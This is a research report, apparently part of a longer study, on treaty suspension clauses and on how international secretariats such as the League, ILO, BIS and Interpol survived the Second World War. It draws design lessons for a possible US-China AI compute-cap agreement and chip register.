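The United States, France and Britain, with most of the British dominions and India, then signed a narrower treaty in London in March 1936. It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required each party to send the others its annual building programme and give four months' notice before laying a keel. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), the head of the American delegation regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage. Italy joined in 1938, but Japan never did. An article from the US Naval Institute (USNI) endorses the historian Stephen Pelz's view that the conference's failure began a naval race that culminated at Pearl Harbor.

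Article 24, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the outline of the Washington clause but gave a belligerent more freedom. A party at war could suspend "any or all" of its obligations, with no minimum kept in force, if it considered that the war materially affected its naval needs. It had to tell the other parties promptly which obligations it was suspending, but no longer had to do so in advance.

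The London text also changed how a suspension would end. After the fighting, the parties would consult "with a view to fixing a date" on which the suspended obligations would operate again. If they could not agree on a date, the obligations stayed suspended. Under the Washington clause, a failed conference left the old limits in force, which favored governments that wanted the treaty back. The London wording favored those that did not. The change is only a few words long, and a drafter copying the London text could easily miss it.

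The requirement to specify obligations at least made a partial suspension possible. Britain could have dropped the limits on ship size and kept telling the Americans what it was building. The treaty's peacetime escape clause worked roughly this way. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty built oversized ships, the parties could depart from the limits after three months of consultation, but they still had to send each other the particulars of every ship before laying its keel. The US Department of State's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938* documents how the United States, Britain and France used this flexibility to agree on a higher battleship limit, raising it from 35,000 to 45,000 tons while the treaty continued.

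When war came, Britain, France and Canada each suspended the whole treaty. Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939 and sent its notice the same day. The notice cited Article 24 and suspended "all of the obligations" of the treaty, words the US Department of State (1939) quoted back to the British ambassador. India followed on 6 September and France on 10 September. Simmons (1939), in *The Chargé in Canada (Simmons) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded a Canadian note of 11 September that covered every obligation. Australia and New Zealand had given notice by the third week of the month.

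The United States was neutral, so Article 24 required it to consult the remaining parties about which obligations, if any, each of them might suspend. On 21 September Secretary of State Hull told his embassies in Paris and Rome to ask what the French and Italian governments intended, and authorised them to reveal that the United States had already decided to suspend (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)*). The reply from Bullitt (1939), *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, arrived the next morning. France had suspended the treaty eleven days before Hull asked, and the embassy had sent the French note to Washington with a despatch of 14 September. The London treaty had no secretariat and its parties notified each other through embassies, which left the State Department unsure who was still bound, even among friendly governments.

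On 2 October, Hull (1939) announced in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* that the United States was also suspending all its obligations, citing the suspensions by several other parties. Washington informed Rome by telegram and asked again about Italy's intentions (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Italy (Phillips)*). The treaty had gone from full operation to almost none in 29 days. The consultation had lasted eleven of those days, with no visible attempt to save any of the obligations.

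The suspension by the neutral United States had at least one practical consequence. Article 22 prohibited the parties from giving or selling warships to a foreign navy. In September 1940 the United States transferred 50 old destroyers to Britain in exchange for the use of bases. If Article 22 had been one of the treaty's floor obligations, it would have been an obstacle to the transfer.

The London treaty never restarted. It was due to expire on 31 December 1942, and Article 24 did not stop that clock during a suspension. When Britain gave notice, the treaty had three years and four months left, while the war in Europe lasted five years and eight months. By the time the parties could have met to fix a date for resumption, there was nothing to resume. Britain was also supposed to begin consultations in late 1940 on a conference to write a replacement, which must have seemed a remote concern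 during the Blitz. (Under Article 29, none of the treaty's provisions was to serve as a precedent. Later drafters can reasonably ignore this.)

### Clauses for ships and aircraft

Treaties on civilian transport also have war clauses, though the stakes are lower. *SOLAS 1960* (1960), a convention on safety at sea, sets rules for ships' construction, lifeboats, radios and other matters. Article VI lets a government suspend some or all of the technical regulations in case of "war or other hostilities" if it considers itself affected, whether as a belligerent or as a neutral. The 1948 version mentioned only war. A government that suspends regulations must immediately notify the United Nations agency for shipping, which passes the notice on.

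The convention puts its technical regulations in an annex, separate from its main articles. A government can suspend the annex, but the articles remain in force, and other countries can still inspect its ships in their ports. The suspending government can end the suspension at any time by sending a second notice, without a conference or an agreed date. Resuming alone works for lifeboat rules because a country gains little from its enemy's unsafe ships and loses little by complying first. A government that resumed a compute cap alone would take a much greater risk.

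The 1974 convention that replaced this text contains no war clause. Its drafters evidently thought they could do without one, although navies still attacked merchant ships.

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of modern civil aviation, has the broadest clause of the group. Article 89 provides that in war the convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states concerned, whether belligerent or neutral. A state at peace can claim the same freedom by declaring a national emergency and notifying the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The article does not mention suspension, so no rule is needed for ending one. The freedom presumably ends with the war or the emergency, and the states do not have to meet afterwards.

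| | Washington 1922, Art. XXII | London 1936, Art. 24 | Safety at sea 1960, Art. VI | Chicago 1944, Art. 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War affecting naval defence | War materially affecting naval needs | War or other hostilities | War or declared national emergency |
| Who decides | The state itself | The state itself | The state itself, belligerent or neutral | No decision-maker named |
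| Notice | Before suspension, to all parties | Promptly, to all parties | Immediately, to the Organization | Only for an emergency, to the Council |
| Scope | All but two articles | Any or all obligations | Any or all technical regulations | General freedom of action |
| Floor obligations | Articles XIII and XVII | None | The main articles, including port inspection | None stated |
| End point | End of hostilities | A date for the parties to agree | Whenever the state chooses | None stated |
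| Duty to meet afterwards | Conference | Consultation | None | None |

None of these clauses lets an outside body decide whether a war is serious enough to trigger it. That is probably realistic, since a government at war would ignore an adverse ruling. But a government could invoke any of the clauses over a minor clash if it was willing to claim that the clash was serious enough.

### Treaties that hold a belligerent in

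Two disarmament treaties take the opposite approach. Under Article 20 of the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, a party's withdrawal takes effect six months after it gives notice, but if the party is engaged in an armed conflict then, it remains bound until the conflict ends. Article 17 of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the same rule with a twelve-month notice period.

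The reasoning resembles that behind Article XVII of the Washington treaty. Armies use landmines mainly in wars, so if a belligerent could leave the ban, the ban would restrain it only when it had little reason to lay mines. Both treaties also rely on a fact, whether the state is engaged in an armed conflict on a particular date, rather than on the state's opinion.

No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear treaty, so its rule has never restrained a state that had nuclear weapons. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine convention. All were at peace, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They had military reasons for leaving, and the rule in Article 20 may not have influenced them. But it gave them a good reason not to wait, because a state that delays until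 war breaks out can no longer leave. A similar rule in an AI agreement could make a crisis more dangerous, because a party that expected war would have a reason to withdraw early.

In June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree to begin Ukraine's withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, but because Ukraine was already at war, Article 20 prevented the withdrawal from taking effect until the fighting ended. In July Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General, the convention's depositary, that it was suspending the convention's operation. It argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it ratified the convention in 2005. Several other parties objected that the convention does not permit suspension. Their case is strong, because the parties promise never to use landmines "under any circumstances", and drafters who wrote a special rule for states at war must have foreseen that a party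 might be at war. Ukraine had not reversed its decision by the end of 2025.

### Suspension without a clause

The doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances, set out in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, is deliberately narrow. It applies only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, the parties did not foresee the change, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use the doctrine to escape a treaty on Danube dams. Other attempts have occasionally succeeded. According to a United Nations document, the European Community suspended its cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in 1991 because it considered the effects of the hostilities on trade a radical change. The Community's own court accepted this in 1998.

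Russia relied partly on the same doctrine when it suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, in February 2023. New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia's foreign ministry also accused the United States of a material breach and cited American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits, including the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, but stopped exchanging data and refused inspections. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld most of its own data as a countermeasure. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with the suspension still in place.

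India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty in April 2025. The treaty, signed in 1960, divides six rivers between India and Pakistan and had stayed in operation through their wars of 1965 and 1971. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and announced the next day that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly gave up support for cross-border terrorism. In a letter to Pakistan, India also cited population growth and the need for clean energy as changed circumstances.

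Pakistan replied that the treaty does not allow one party to suspend it and that any diversion of its water would be an act of war. The text supports Pakistan's position on suspension, because Article XII keeps the treaty in force until both governments ratify another treaty to end it. In June 2025 a court of arbitration in The Hague, hearing an existing dispute about Indian dams, found that the treaty does not provide for unilateral suspension and held that India's announcement did not affect the court's jurisdiction. India does not recognise that court and rejected the decision. The ceasefire that ended four days of fighting between the two countries in May did not restore the treaty, which India still held in abeyance in early 2026.

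### Whether a war clause invites suspension

Britain suspended the whole treaty on the day it declared war in 1939, the other belligerents did the same within days, and a neutral government then followed, citing their example. No party used its right to suspend only part of the treaty. A critic of war clauses could argue from this that Article 24 gave each government a respectable justification for doing what its navy already wanted, and removed any embarrassment that might have slowed it down.

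The later cases count against this. Russia, India and Ukraine all suspended treaties that gave them no clear right to do so, and the drafters of the landmine convention, which Ukraine suspended, had tried to keep belligerents bound by it. The comparison is rough, because far more treaties lack war clauses than have them, so more suspensions are bound to occur among treaties without them. The Washington treaty's war clause is slightly better evidence. Japan and Italy fought wars apparently without using it, but neither needed to, because China and Ethiopia posed no threat to their battle fleets. Japan also avoided calling its campaign in Manchuria a war.

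Britain would probably have abandoned the treaty's limit on battleship guns in 1939 even without Article 24. It is less clear that the United States would have done so. It was at peace, and the clause let it suspend without showing any need of its own once others had suspended and consultation had failed. But its main naval rival was already outside the treaty and its main partners had stopped applying it, so it had little reason to stay. The evidence therefore suggests that a war clause makes little difference to a state fighting a major war and may make it easier for neutrals to follow. If ten neutral states had joined a compute cap, the drafters would want to make it harder for them to follow the belligerents in suspending than it was in 1939, perhaps by requiring a neutral to show that the others' suspension had harmed it.

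### Whether a clause keeps suspension reversible

The argument for war clauses is that they give a government at war a milder option than termination. This worked legally in 1939. Every government used the word "suspend" and cited the same article, and no government used its notice to dispute another party's right to act. Newspapers missed the distinction. In New Zealand, the Gisborne Herald's *Treaties Denounced* (1939) reported that Britain was denouncing its naval treaties, and Papers Past's *Naval Treaty* reported that Britain was revoking and renouncing the 1936 treaty. This could matter after a war, when a government has to explain why a treaty the public thought had ended is binding again.

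Governments also choose suspension when no clause provides for it. Russia could have withdrawn from New START with three months' notice, but it chose to suspend the treaty while keeping to its limits, and India placed the Indus Waters Treaty in "abeyance". They may have wanted a bargaining chip, which a terminated treaty cannot provide. A war clause therefore does not seem to be what makes governments prefer suspension to withdrawal, but it does settle the terms. In 1939 all parties agreed that the treaty was suspended, while in the recent cases the other parties insisted that it was still in force. A clause can also specify the event that ends the suspension. Without one, Russia and India each set political conditions for returning, and they alone would decide whether the other side had met them.

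A suspended treaty can return quickly when the state that suspended it wants it back. In August 1941, while the United States was still neutral, President Roosevelt suspended an international convention that limited how heavily merchant ships could be loaded. The convention had no clause permitting this, so his lawyers argued that circumstances had changed. President Truman revoked the suspension in December 1945 without needing a new ratification. This was less than four months after Japan's formal surrender and more than six years before the peace treaty with Japan took effect. The precedent is limited, however, because no country's security depended on the loading limits.

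Arms control has a worse record. Russia suspended the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, in December 2007. That treaty also lacked a suspension clause. The suspension lasted almost sixteen years, until Russia withdrew in November 2023. The NATO members in the treaty then suspended it as well.

The 1936 naval treaty expired after three years and four months of suspension, and New START after just under three years. Until then, their parties had kept the option of returning. The Washington clause would have had the same weakness, because nothing in Article XXII extended the treaty's term if a party suspended it. Drafters can correct this with a sentence that pauses the treaty's term during a suspension. An AI agreement would need that sentence more than most treaties, since governments unsure how fast the technology will move are likely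 to insist on a short term.

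## Case histories of international secretariats during and after the Second World War

A clause that pauses a treaty's term formally preserves the treaty, but someone still has to store the register, pay the remaining staff and call the first meeting after the war. Several international organisations in Europe had to manage this work between 1939 and 1945. Some survived with their files and a fraction of their staff, and one became a tool of the German police. The League of Nations stopped its work on disarmament, which most resembled a limit on AI.

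### The League in Geneva

Edwards (2013), in *The Wartime Experience of the League of Nations, 1939-47*, counts 654 League staff in 1939 and 99 in 1943. The staff cuts began before the war, because every state that left the League stopped paying dues. Secretary-General Joseph Avenol also wanted a small wartime staff, and he let officials choose whether to go home and serve their own governments. His deputy Frank Walters objected that the League would lose its ablest people and that the remaining staff would be less representative of its members.

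In December 1939 the member states gave Avenol authority to keep the League's administrative and technical work going. Six months later France fell, the members could no longer meet, and colleagues accused him of planning to put the organisation at the service of Germany and Italy, which he denied. Mayer, in *The ILO during World War II*, says he openly sympathised with the Axis, while Edwards considers him an opportunist who was adjusting to what looked like the winning side.

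That summer Avenol ordered the treasurer, Seymour Jacklin, to move League funds from British and American banks to Switzerland, and gave no reason. Jacklin refused and divided the money into earmarked funds that Avenol could not easily touch. Avenol left office at the end of August. An AI secretariat would have the same weakness if its director alone could move the money and open the chip register, because an enemy would need to win over only that one person.

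Since the Assembly could not elect a successor, the other deputy, Seán Lester, became acting secretary-general with the written consent of the Supervisory Commission, a small committee that oversaw the League's finances. The commission then had to agree a budget for 1941. The Swiss president asked it not to meet at League headquarters, so it met in Lisbon. Finland at first forbade its member on the commission to attend because it feared a press campaign in Germany and Italy. Spain turned Lester's party back at the frontier. He gave the budget papers to Norwegian diplomats who were crossing, returned to Geneva and took part by telephone.

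The Secretariat received about 3.7 million Swiss francs for 1941, down from just over 12 million in 1939. The budget was poor, but a commission of a few people was able to pass it when a full conference of governments was impossible. Because the commission's members sat as individuals, Britain could argue that Finland was not taking sides by letting its member attend. An AI agreement could use a similar commission.

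The Swiss government was nervous enough to press the League to keep out of sight, although Germany never invaded Switzerland. In July 1940 Avenol decided to move the remaining staff into the library so that they would look less significant to the Germans. Letters and telegrams arrived late and censored.

### Offices that crossed the Atlantic

The International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and unions set standards for working conditions, started planning earlier. In February 1939 its Governing Body set up a committee on emergency measures, and the organisation soon cut its staff from 498 to 316. Its first choice of refuge was Vichy, a French spa town with plenty of hotel rooms, where both the ILO and the League planned to flee if Germany attacked Switzerland. The ILO leased a building there and filled it with duplicate files. In 1940 the German army used the building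 as a headquarters, and officers dined in the rooms where the files were stored, but the ILO later recovered the files intact.

The ILO's American director, John Winant, then asked the United States to host it. The State Department refused twice because it doubted that Congress would protect the ILO's independence there. Canada agreed, and McGill University in Montreal offered space. The ILO's founding articles tied its staff to Geneva, so Winant argued that he was moving only indispensable people to a temporary "working centre" while the Office stayed in Switzerland, where a few officials handled liaison and archives. A secretariat could avoid having to make this argument by writing a rule into its charter in peacetime that allows essential staff to move temporarily without moving its official seat.

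Forty staff from 18 countries, about 8% of the prewar total, went to Montreal. McGill Library's *Interruption* also gives the figure of 40. The Vichy government forbade French officials to go to a belligerent country, so they had to wait in the United States. The ILO also kept offices in Geneva, New Delhi and Caracas, according to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. By 1944 the Montreal staff had grown to 143. Mayer attributes this growth mainly to money. The ILO's 1941 budget was 60% below its 1939 budget, but members now paid their dues directly to it rather than through the League. About three-quarters came from the Commonwealth, the United States, India and China. Only five of the ILO's 57 members left between 1939 and 1944.

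The ILO stopped adopting new labour standards for much of the war but kept checking whether governments applied existing ones. It asked for shorter reports than in peacetime, and about 60% of the governments replied. It also advised Latin American countries on social insurance and doubled the number of its publications. Someone in Germany printed a pirate edition of its *International Labour Review* with a swastika on the cover.

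The ILO was supposed to be neutral, but its leaders openly wanted the Allies to win. In autumn 1941 it held a conference in New York. Kott, in *Organizing World Peace*, counts delegates from 25 states, while Mayer counts 34. According to *Phelan, Edward Joseph*, IO BIO's biography of Winant's successor, the implicit aim was to win American support for joining the war. Taking sides worked for the ILO because the Allies won and the defeated countries later rejoined. A secretariat serving the United States and China could not do the same. If its staff moved to Montreal and helped the Americans, China would have good reason never to readmit them.

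The Soviet Union, one of the victors, opposed the ILO. The League had expelled it in December 1939 for invading Finland, which also ended its ILO membership. By 1944 Moscow was openly hostile, and the Americans cared more about an agreement with Moscow than about the ILO. At the 1945 conference that founded the United Nations, the ILO had only a small delegation with consultative status. The Soviet Union refused to deal with the ILO's head, Edward Phelan, because he came from neutral Ireland. A drafter might choose a director from a neutral country to reassure both sides, but the victors may later hold that neutrality against the director.

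Phelan was also only acting director from February 1941 until September 1946, when the Governing Body appointed him director with effect from 1941. IO BIO describes him as lacking the authority to enforce his decisions. In December 1939 the League's Assembly handled its expert committees better by extending every expert's appointment until the political bodies could meet again. Applied to the MIRI draft, the same rule would keep the Director-General in office if the term ended during a war.

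The ILO held its first postwar conference in Paris in October 1945, a month after Japan's formal surrender. In May 1946 it reached an agreement that made it the United Nations' first specialised agency. Mayer writes that the Montreal staff returned to Geneva in waves during 1945, though a plaque at McGill gives 1948 as the end date for the wartime headquarters.

The League's economists left Geneva too. In June 1940, Princeton University offered the League's technical staff free offices. Avenol refused, but after he announced his resignation, Alexander Loveday, the head of the economic section, sailed with seven colleagues and their families. By summer 1945 nearly forty people worked at Princeton, and a $50,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation paid for studies of the Depression and its causes. The economists hoped to advise the governments that would rebuild the world economy, but those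 governments were busy fighting and largely ignored them for several years. The section never returned to Geneva as a League body, and the United Nations took over its statistical work in 1946.

### What governments still reported

Of all these bodies, the Permanent Central Opium Board did the work most similar to what an AI secretariat would do with chips. Its eight experts, who were independent of their governments, tracked the movement of drugs between countries. The Board could ask a country to explain if it seemed to be accumulating too much of a drug. In early 1941 part of its staff opened a branch office in Washington, together with a sister body that supervised estimates of each country's needs. The State Department found this easier than hosting the ILO because a branch office did not require the approval of Congress and the United States had joined several of the drug treaties.

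The parties to those treaties, especially the Allies, kept sending figures during the war. This is encouraging for a chip register, but the reasons are less encouraging. Armies need morphine, and counting legal supplies is little burden to them. Governments withheld anything that might reveal shipping routes, and the Board could no longer challenge governments that broke the rules. Its staff spent much of their time planning how to restore controls where they had lapsed. In 1943 Britain and the Netherlands announced a ban on opium smoking in their Far Eastern territories. Japan occupied those territories at the time, so neither government had to enforce the ban yet.

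Wartime secrecy can extend even to public health data. The League collected reports of epidemics through an office in Singapore, and by 1941 the British and French colonial authorities were withholding statistics that might expose a weakness to an enemy. The office closed in February 1942, a week before the Japanese invasion. Its director considered moving to India, but the authorities there also regarded disease figures as useful to the enemy. He tried working from Australia instead, but collected too little information to justify the expense and stopped in November. Governments that would not share disease figures with a friendly health office would not report their AI chips to a body that included the enemy.

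Published material was easier to get. The League's library had a librarian and six staff, who kept collecting official statistics by purchase, gift and exchange. They obtained volumes from Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union, and the German consulate in Geneva supplied the official publications of the Third Reich. As governments stopped answering questionnaires, the League's statisticians relied more on these books for their yearbook. An AI secretariat could similarly keep a rough wartime register from company accounts, trade figures and satellite images. The register would probably miss a hidden cluster of 1,600 chips, but it would give inspectors a starting point.

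### The postal and telegraph bureaux in Bern

Two older organisations, the postal and telegraph unions, stayed in Bern, where each had a small permanent bureau. Delegates signed the treaty founding the postal union there on 9 October 1874. Herren (2024), in *The story of the Universal Postal Union*, treats the choice of city as a political success for the Swiss, who had already attracted the telegraph union. LONSEA's *International Union of Telecommunications* describes the telegraph union's bureau in the 1930s as controlled by the Swiss government, with a director, two vice-directors, and secretarial and technical staff.

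A host government that supervises an international office can keep it running when the member states cannot meet. Reinhold Furrer became director of the postal bureau in January 1938 and died in November 1944. Dodis, a Swiss database of diplomatic documents, lists Alois Muri as director from 1945, so the post did not stay empty for long. The United States and China could let a neutral host name a temporary head for the technical body in the MIRI draft, if both trusted the host.

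The postal and telegraph bureaux did modest work. Before the war, the postal bureau published a monthly journal in four languages, general statistics and an alphabetical list of all the world's post offices, according to LONSEA's *International Bureau of the Universal Postal Union*. The telegraph bureau also published a monthly journal. The masthead above *La Conférence des plénipotentiaires d'Atlantic City, 1947* (1947) numbers the December 1947 issue as volume 14, year 14, which suggests that the journal did not skip a year during the war. In 1942 Germany set up a rival European postal and telecommunications union, which did not outlast the war.

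The postal union's governing congress was much slower to return. The United Nations lists no congress between Buenos Aires in 1939 and Paris in 1947. The Paris congress sat from 6 May to 5 July, with delegates from 76 countries and about 700 items to consider, according to *Universal Postal Union* (1948). The first international radio conference since the war opened in Atlantic City on 16 May 1947, according to Mili's *Twenty-five years ago…Atlantic City* (1972). The telegraph union, by then called the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), became a United Nations agency that year and moved its headquarters to Geneva in 1948, according to an ITU chronology.

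The eight-year gap between postal congresses was only three years longer than the usual five, and the 1939 rules for exchanging letters were still usable. A compute cap becomes outdated much faster, so an AI secretariat that only preserved the old limits would have little of value to restore after eight years.

### The court that handed over its files

The Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague, which decided disputes between states, wanted arrangements for its archives settled before an emergency. According to its report for the war years, the registrar secured the essential documents and sent the original minutes to the League's archives in Geneva. When Germany invaded the neutral Netherlands in May 1940, the court's president and registrar had to leave The Hague. The staff had already gathered the essential data for that year's report, which finally appeared in a volume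 covering June 1939 to December 1945.

During the war, the Permanent Court of International Justice moved to Geneva and decided no more cases. Governments then replaced it with the International Court of Justice, whose statute closely followed the old one. The old Court's judges resigned in January 1946, and the League dissolved it in April. That same month, the new court held its first public sitting in the old Court's prewar building. It had the old Court's archives and the same president.

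Where a treaty in force sent disputes to the old court, Article 37 of that statute sent them to the new one, as long as the states involved had accepted the new statute. Article 36 did the same for declarations in which states had accepted the old court's authority, so nobody had to amend the treaties one by one. An AI agreement could similarly assign inspections to its technical body "or any successor the parties accept", so that the parties would not have to renegotiate the cap if the organisation ceased to exist.

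### A captured secretariat

The International Criminal Police Commission, now Interpol, had its headquarters in Vienna, and the head of the Vienna police was its president. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and replaced the police chief, which gave it control of the commission's presidency. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Nazi security police, became president in 1940. The headquarters moved to a villa in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee in April 1941 (some accounts give 1942) and was connected to the security police's teleprinter network. Most member states withdrew their support. *The Logic of Nazification* (Deflem, 2002) is a case study of the commission.

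The commission's files on international criminals, including fingerprints and photographs, also went to Berlin, where the chief of the German criminal police took charge of them. The commission's wanted notices began to include people who had forged baptism certificates and travel papers to help Jews escape.

Some of the danger predated the Nazi takeover of the commission in 1938. Police forces had agreed through the commission in 1931 on a common framework for controlling Roma and Sinti across borders, and they could not take back the records they had already shared. *The Evolution of International Policing against Gypsies in Central Europe, 1870-1945* traces this agreement and concludes that the commission's surveillance eased the way to the genocide of Roma and Sinti.

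A chip register would create a different risk. It would list the location and size of every large data centre, which an enemy could use to choose targets in wartime. A complete register could do more harm if captured than if lost, so preserving the records cannot be the only aim. The League's experience in Vichy shows how quickly a safe place can fall to an enemy.

The police commission survived. Belgian police organised a conference in Brussels in 1946, and the members moved the headquarters to Paris. The commission would count as a success in a list of organisations that lasted through the war.

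### A bank with members on both sides

The Bank for International Settlements in Basel came closer than the ILO to doing what an AI secretariat would have to do. It belonged to central banks, funded itself from its own earnings and kept members from both sides of the war. British, French, German, Italian and Japanese central bankers had seats on its board, although the board stopped meeting. From 1940 an American, Thomas McKittrick, ran the bank under a policy of strict neutrality.

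The reputation of the Bank for International Settlements had already suffered. In March 1939, after German troops entered Prague, the bank carried out an order to transfer Czechoslovak gold to Germany's central bank. The order was formally valid, but it was easy to guess that Germany had obtained it by coercion. During the war the bank accepted German interest payments in gold. Investigators later found that the Germans had looted about 3.7 tonnes of this gold, which the bank gave back in 1948.

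In July 1944 the Allied conference at Bretton Woods recommended closing the Bank for International Settlements as soon as possible. Governments never closed it, and its board met again in December 1946. The bank probably survived partly because European central bankers still found it useful.

Staff of an AI secretariat could make the same mistake the bank made in 1939. Suppose one belligerent asks for the latest declared locations of the other's chips, as the agreement entitles it to do in peacetime. An official who follows the rules would be helping it choose targets. Neutral staff need to know before a war which routine requests they should stop answering.

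### Work that stopped

The League's sections for political affairs, minorities and disarmament almost disappeared. Edwards explains that their work depended on regular meetings of the Assembly and Council, where governments could put pressure on a state that broke its promises. Without these meetings, staff could write to governments and update files, but they could not make anyone comply. One official answered questions about both intellectual cooperation and the past work of the commission on mandates (the former German and Turkish colonies that League members governed). A dormant function evidently needs very few people if they only have to keep its files usable.

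The League's disarmament work was failing well before the war. Its disarmament conference opened in 1932 and broke down two years later without a treaty. The League still published a yearbook of national armaments, its closest equivalent to a chip register, but the last edition covered 1939–40. After the war, the United Nations created new commissions for atomic energy in 1946 and conventional arms in 1947. The atomic bomb had changed what governments most needed to limit, so even a disarmament section preserved intact would have had the wrong expertise. Inspectors who know how to count training clusters could have the same problem if the main danger after a war is a system that already exists.

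The League's Institute of Intellectual Cooperation in Paris had no evacuation plan. As the Germans advanced in 1940, its director paid the staff, gave them three months' leave and flew to the United States. He then told the British that he did not intend to reopen the institute there. After the war, UNESCO, a new United Nations agency, took up the institute's field of work.

### Comparing the cases

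| Body | Wartime seat | Main wartime work | First full postwar meeting | Who resumed the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Montreal | Labour studies, advice, monitoring | October 1945 | The same organisation |
| Postal bureau | Bern | Keeping the postal union's office | May 1947 | The same organisation |
| Telegraph bureau | Bern | Keeping the union's office and journal | May 1947 | The same organisation |
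| Drug-control bodies | Washington and Geneva | Collecting figures, planning controls | November 1946, a new UN commission | The same boards under the UN |
| League economists | Princeton | Statistics and reconstruction studies | None of their own | UN staff |
| Permanent Court | Geneva | Safeguarding archives | April 1946, the new court | A new court |
| Police commission | Vienna, then Berlin | German police work | 1946 | The same body, reorganised |
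| Bank for International Settlements | Basel | Limited banking | December 1946, board only | The same bank |
| League disarmament work | Geneva | Almost none | None | New UN commissions |

The meetings that did take place were held between one and twenty months after Japan's surrender, years before the peace treaty with Japan took effect. Organisations did not have to wait for a general settlement to meet, although under an AI agreement a meeting alone would not return inspectors to data centres.

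A neutral seat helped the bureaux in Bern and the bank in Basel, but relying on neutrality was risky. Of the twenty-two European countries that declared neutrality at the outbreak of war, only five stayed out of it. The Court lost the protection of Dutch neutrality when the Germans reached The Hague. Distance from the fighting protected the ILO better than neutrality would have, but only because the ILO was willing to work on Allied territory. For an agreement between the United States and China, a neutral host far from the Pacific would be better than one close to it, and adding a second site would be better still.

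Whether a secretariat did useful wartime work better distinguishes the survivors from the failures. Governments wanted mail, labour advice and drug figures, but did not want anyone counting their armaments. A compute cap would normally be unwelcome too. But both sides might fear misaligned AI, and a secretariat could build its wartime work around that shared fear, for example by passing on warnings about dangerous system failures. It is uncertain whether enemies would use such a service, though both would have some reason to.

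Having its own income helped the Bank for International Settlements survive but did not make it popular. The League had no comparable income, and its economists depended partly on American charity. The ILO benefited from a simple change in how members paid. An endowment would help an AI secretariat last longer during a war, but the parties would still have to want the organisation back.

The ILO benefited most from great-power sponsorship. Greater Kashmir's *UN labour body, survivor from League of Nations, turns 100* attributes the ILO's survival largely to President Roosevelt's election, which brought the United States into the organisation in 1934. The drug staff and the economists also found American hosts. The police commission had a powerful sponsor too, but in its case the sponsorship was a problem. In a war between the United States and China, the two natural sponsors of an agreement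 between them would be enemies, so money and protection would have to come from countries outside the fighting.

These cases probably make survival look easier than it was, because historians favour the survivors. Mayer drew on a scholar's thesis for his account of the ILO, which he gave to a French association that promotes the ILO's values. Most of the survivors did technical work, and none limited a decisive weapon. They also went through the same war, which the Allies won outright, and the United States sheltered or backed most of those that did well. Because the nine cases have so much in common, they count as only a few independent observations.

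## Statistical studies of which international organisations survive

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, compiled a list of 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of the 561 (39%) had ceased to exist.

Many of these deaths were not entirely final, since successors replaced 61 of the organisations and another 40 merged with an existing body or joined one. Members dissolved 58 outright, and four expired with their founding treaties. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni assumes that a further 48 fell into disuse because they showed no visible activity for ten years. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that no longer exist and found that legal arrangements and assets carried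 over to other bodies in 21 cases. A chip register could likewise outlast the organisation that kept it. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that successors are common for technical organisations and unusual for security ones.

She adopted the ten-year rule partly because most organisations that stay inactive for ten years never start again. This suggests that a long planned dormancy is risky, although her data do not separate organisations whose members meant to return from those whose members had forgotten them.

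Organisations are also most likely to die when they are young. Among those that died, the average age at death was 23 years, and 22% died in their first decade. An AI body founded a few years before a war would be at higher risk than an older one even without the war.

### Deaths in wartime

The death rate of international organisations rose sharply around the world wars. In the first decade of the twentieth century, 4% of existing organisations died, compared with 19% in the 1910s, 25% in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s. Among European regional organisations, the rate was 78% in the 1930s and 67% in the 1940s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

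She looked more closely at the 47 organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War. She counted any that had died by 1929 as casualties, to allow for slow deaths. Her table lists 16 casualties, though her text implies 17. Survivors had an average of 14 members in 1914, compared with seven for casualties. Age made almost no difference. Of the 19 technical organisations, 17 survived, while both security organisations died.

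One technical body that did not survive was a secretariat for standardising drug names, which had only nine member states when war cut its funding and made travel difficult. The commissions that ran navigation on the Danube and the Rhine did survive, although they were European and strategically important. The Danube commission collected dues from ships and could borrow money, so it depended less on its members' budgets. But after the war it lost Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey as members. An AI body that survived by expelling China or the United States would be of little use for a mutual cap.

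A second study, Debre and Dijkstra's *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2020), found no clear effect of war on survival in a sample of 150 organisations covering 1815 to 2014. Debre and Dijkstra counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, went more than ten years without a full meeting or lost its secretariat, provided that no other body had replaced or absorbed it. By this stricter definition, 36 had died, 16 had successors, nine had become part of another organisation and 89 were still alive.

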